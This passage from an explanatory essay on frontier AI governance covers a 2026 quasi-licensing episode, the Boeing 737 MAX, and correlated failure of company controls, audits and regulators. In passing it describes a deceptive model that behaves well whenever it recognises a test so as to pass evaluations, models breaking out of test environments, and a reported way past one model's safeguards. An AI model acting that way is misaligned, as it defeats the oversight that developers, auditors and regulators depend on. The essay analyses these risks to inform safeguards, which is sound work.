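Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently crush his competition. Stout expects federal review of each new model to become a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. As more specific evidence, the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal described "preemption" (overriding other laws) in far more detail than the measurements and institutions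 its safety benefits would depend on.

A proposal can be sound even if its backers are self-interested, so it makes sense to look at whom it would bind. The state laws apply their main duties only to large developers, which exempts most potential competitors. Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A company that spends heavily on compliance may still gain if its rivals can't afford to, so lawmakers should be especially suspicious of rules that cost a small developer as much as a large one.

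National rules may also push work abroad. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, warns that US limits on frontier models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. An article in Lawfare similarly suggests that US controls on chip exports may have sped up China's progress. On OpenRouter, a platform that directs requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures can't show that the controls sped up China's progress, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical and the Chinese models' low prices could also explain the growth.

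A government can apply its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. This gives developers much less reason to relocate. Such rules do little to stop a criminal who downloads a capable foreign model and runs it privately, and this gap in any national licensing scheme will widen as those models improve. Amodei proposes coordination between democracies, but that would exclude the country that critics worry about most.

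### June 2026: licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release, mainly so it could check for dangerous hacking abilities. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes it as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

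Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everybody. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Commerce most likely used export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter and without public consultation. The government had never used such rules to restrict access to an AI model. It is uncertain whether they apply, because people who use a model online receive its answers but not its weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it an unsettled question whether the provider has exported anything.

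The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to LBC. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

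On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had told the government about. It launched the model more broadly only after the administration approved this in July.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, and gives the reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Together, the government's steps let it decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it, although no single step amounts to a licence. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose two products has good reason to treat the government's next request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though the two think tanks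 are usually on opposite sides politically.

An ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and lets applicants appeal. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. An article in Just Security adds that a mandatory permit scheme would need a statutory basis, which the order doesn't claim to have.

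The episode strongly supports one argument for regulation, since no auditor could have taken two models off the market in an evening. It also weakens the claim that governments are always too slow. But the government was quick because it skipped the steps that would have let outsiders judge its decision, so it is hard to know whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. These facts strongly support critics' concerns about political favouritism. As a remedy, Conner suggests a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

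### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulation has most of what was missing in June 2026, including detailed standards, decades of experience and an undisputed power to ground an aircraft. The FAA still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

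The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft. For decades it has let employees paid by the manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made MCAS, a part of the flight-control software, considerably more powerful than it had first told the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first 737 MAX crash.

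A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about that result. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work as Boeing employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

The argument about expertise is most serious when a regulator that knows less than the company delegates part of its job to the company, and then knows even less about that part. The company's employees who do this work face the same conflict of interest as an auditor whom the developer pays.

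The case also shows that a power to stop something does little good if officials hesitate to use it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already done so.

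Supporters of regulation can reply that, under the same system of delegation, US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. On this view, the FAA erred by losing track of a critical feature after delegating it, and Congress tried to correct that in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on critical features.

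An AI regulator could divide the work similarly, leaving routine tests to developers and having its own staff review anything that is new or depends on an untested assumption. It would need staff skilled enough to tell which is which. Aviation regulators also had flight data from the first crash, which pointed to MCAS within weeks, and years of ordinary flights to compare it with. A regulator of frontier AI would have far less to learn from, and the first disaster might be much larger than a plane crash.

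## Can one safeguard make up for the failure of another?

The FAA was supposed to catch Boeing's mistakes, but it relied on Boeing's analysis and missed the same flaw. Industries that handle serious hazards still prefer several safeguards to one, an approach called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear plants, which need reliable equipment as well as surveillance and emergency plans in case the equipment fails.

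The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), Reason argued that the one "active failure" that directly leads to an accident usually has several "latent failures" behind it. In the attack on Hugging Face, the decision to let a test continue after an alert could count as the active failure, and the flaws in OpenAI's internal server as latent ones.

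Critics find the Swiss cheese model too simple and too static, as *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, acknowledges. The second criticism matters a great deal for AI, because a safeguard's weaknesses can grow even when nobody changes the safeguard. AISI's open internet access was an acceptable risk with weaker models but became a serious one as models grew more capable.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but warns that this approach is unlikely to be enough on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents. An accident gets past every layer only by chance, but a thief or a hostile government can search for a way through.

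### Three safeguards that each miss one hazard in ten

Suppose that a company's controls, an external audit and a regulator each miss one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same hazard one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to ten such safeguards, which would all fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, they would fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard.

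Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate where with the *beta-factor model*, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that it splits each component's failures into an independent part and a share, β, that comes from a common cause. A simplified version for three safeguards, each of which misses a hazard with probability *p*, is:

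*P* ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

The first term is the chance that a common cause defeats all three safeguards, and the second is the chance that all three fail separately on the same hazard. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.011, roughly ten times the 0.001 for independent safeguards, even though only a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause.

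| Safeguards | Each misses | Share with a common cause (β) | All miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1.07% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 0.59% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 2.58% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a fourth safeguard with the same weakness as the other three hardly helps. Halving β, for instance by having auditors write their own tests, helps almost as much as halving every safeguard's miss rate.

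Nobody has measured β for AI safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an industrial checklist that gives values of 1% to 10% for equipment such as sensors, and an older one that gives values up to 30%. β is probably higher for auditors and regulators, because they read each other's reports. However, the model assumes that a common cause always defeats all three safeguards, when it may defeat only two. Risk assessments for US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

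The arithmetic also holds only if every safeguard gets a chance to stop every hazard, which is often not the case. An AI model can break out of a test environment and into another company's systems within days, while an auditor may visit once a year. Suppose the auditor and the regulator each get a chance to act on only one hazard in five, and catch 90% of those. Each then misses 82% of all hazards, and the three safeguards together miss 6.7%, even if they are independent. For fast-moving hazards, an audit is therefore better understood as a way to fix weaknesses in the company's controls than as an additional layer of defense.

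### What could defeat all three at once

Rausand and Lundteigen separate the causes of a common-cause failure into a *root cause*, which is the underlying fault, and a *coupling factor*, which exposes several safeguards to that fault. Typical coupling factors are shared staff, procedures and software.

A shared source of evidence is the most obvious coupling factor in AI. Suppose a company's test gives a model too little time and therefore underestimates its hacking ability. The company designs a filter for the level of ability the test measured, the auditor confirms that staff ran the test as described, and the regulator reads a summary. All three are wrong about the model, although each did what it was asked. The company could fix the root cause with a better test. An auditor who runs different tests removes the coupling factor, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the company's test.

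Using different tests may still not help if the model is deceptive. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. The three techniques that need the fewest extra resources with current training methods shared five of the seven failure conditions. One of these was a model learning early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than experiment. They did not include safety evaluations, but suggest that these could be valuable extra layers because they differ so much from training. However, a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both the company's evaluation and the auditor's, and the regulator would receive two falsely reassuring reports.

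Companies also increasingly use AI to check AI. OpenAI uses automated investigators to monitor its models, and Anthropic used Claude to search for incidents in its records. If auditors and regulators use similar models, they may all overlook the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment where five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same ways. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. So buying a checker from a different company may not provide much independence.

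Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same experts. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both. A regulator that wanted a second opinion would have to recruit from the same small field. Training more evaluators would reduce this problem only if some of them learned to look for different things.

Companies, auditors and governments can all be under pressure to let development continue, because companies want to launch, auditors want to keep their access, and governments don't want their countries to fall behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but four similar retreats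 are hard to explain by any one company's circumstances. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

### How the safeguards affect one another

Each safeguard can make the others better or worse, which the formula does not account for. An audit, for example, can improve controls before the auditor finds anything. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, and Gujarat's dirtiest factories polluted less once they expected honest readings.

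Audits also depend on operational controls such as record-keeping. An auditor can't establish what a model did last month if the company kept no logs, and a regulator who relies on the auditor won't find out either. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*, in which one failure leads to the next. Good record-keeping may therefore deserve more attention than its direct effect on safety would justify.

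Laws can make audits mandatory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, whose duties would include reporting incidents. This makes sense because the companies that most need an evaluator may be the least likely to invite one.

A clean audit can make engineers less careful, so that the controls miss *k* times as many hazards as before. If the auditor misses a share *a* of the hazards that get past the controls, the company is less safe than it would have been without an audit whenever *k* × *a* is greater than 1. The weaker the audit, the less carelessness it takes to cancel out its benefit. If the auditor misses 10% of these hazards, the benefit is gone once the controls miss ten times as many as before. If the auditor misses 80%, it is gone once the controls miss 25% more.

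An audit can also protect a developer in court. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages because of some risk, and could remove the risk for $30 million. Removing it would save the developer $20 million. But if a favourable audit would halve its chance of losing in court, it expects to pay only $25 million, and removing the risk no longer saves it money, even though the victims' expected losses haven't changed. Courts can limit this effect by treating an audit as evidence of care but not as proof, as California's SB 813 does.

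Engineers could stop writing down their doubts if they know that an auditor, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer may read their notes. Lawmakers could protect candid internal reports from some uses in court, but if they protect too much, victims can't prove that a company knew about a danger.

### The view that no combination is enough during a race

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*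 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges from CAIS: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. CAIS also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, which seems unfair, since the company announced the February change and published its reasons. The charge about racing is harder to answer, because Amodei writes that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", yet METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

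The statement doesn't say that controls, audits and regulation are insufficient together, and its signatories would not agree on what to do instead. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants governments to ban superintelligence. The statement is better evidence of widespread distrust of one company's promises than of support for any policy.

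Still, a race could weaken every safeguard at once. Developers have less time to test, auditors see models later, and legislators worry about losing to China. If this doubled each safeguard's miss rate to 20%, the chance that all three miss a given hazard would rise from 1.1% to 2.6% (last row of the table). *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter, also describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their commitments so they can keep up with competitors, which speeds up development and gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

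Some writers go further and call for a halt. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act before another warning shot. The most detailed case for a halt is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They consider several possible futures and call the one most like the present, with light regulation and companies racing each other, "extremely unsafe".

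In a later MIRI report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that stricter regulation would not solve the problem either. They say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a system much smarter than people share human values. In the beta-factor model, this ignorance is a common cause with a β close to 1. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the best available method, but if the method doesn't work, neither the audit nor a law requiring one will help. MIRI also expects the first serious failure to be irreversible, so nobody could learn from it and improve the safeguards.

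Much depends on whether researchers can learn to control such systems by studying weaker ones. Amodei thinks they can. He writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two for this research could greatly reduce the risk, and wants to slow development without stopping it. Scher and colleagues accept that even a short pause might help substantially, but doubt it would be long enough and want to prepare for a halt that could last decades.

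The incidents of 2026 show that companies failed to contain current models, mostly through ordinary mistakes that they could correct. They don't settle the question, because MIRI's argument concerns systems that may not exist for years, and with those systems good corrections may come too late. But anyone who thinks that argument has even a modest chance of being right has a reason not to rely on audits and controls alone.

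### Checking an agreed limit

Supporters of audits and controls can reply that a limit on AI development would depend on them. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: building more capable AI safely, judging how risky a development is, and holding back when necessary. Controls mainly help with building safely, and audits with judging the risk. Neither can force a company to hold back, but a government that wants to do so needs to know what the company is doing.

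MIRI's own proposal shows how much checking a halt would require. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in several US state laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover far more than the largest companies. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

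A company's internal controls could make some of the work of verifying a halt easier. For example, an inspector could compare records from OpenAI's system for halting its models with electricity use and the number of chips in the building. But current outside assessors work at companies that invited them, while an inspector enforcing a halt would have to assume that some companies or governments were cheating. This would require close to the highest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, which nobody has yet achieved.

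Better verification could also help with less ambitious limits. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if its competitors don't follow. He concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether the pause was working. Auditors inside the competing companies could make that evidence much clearer.

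This is a good argument for building the capacity to audit, but it doesn't answer the objection that companies are racing now. An auditor can verify a limit only after somebody has agreed to one, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. A company could meanwhile use favourable audits to reassure investors as it continues to race. The CAIS statement makes much the same complaint about safety branding. Barnett and Scher propose building the means to monitor and stop AI development before governments decide whether to use them. People who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary could support that too.

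Monitoring chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^24 in about four years and could escape the proposed ban, so they also want to restrict some research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose to verify the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

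Those interviews would need to be much freer than the ones assessors can hold today. Apollo Research, for example, has agreed to involve OpenAI before talking in any depth to employees OpenAI hasn't approved. An inspector looking for a secret research project could not accept that condition.
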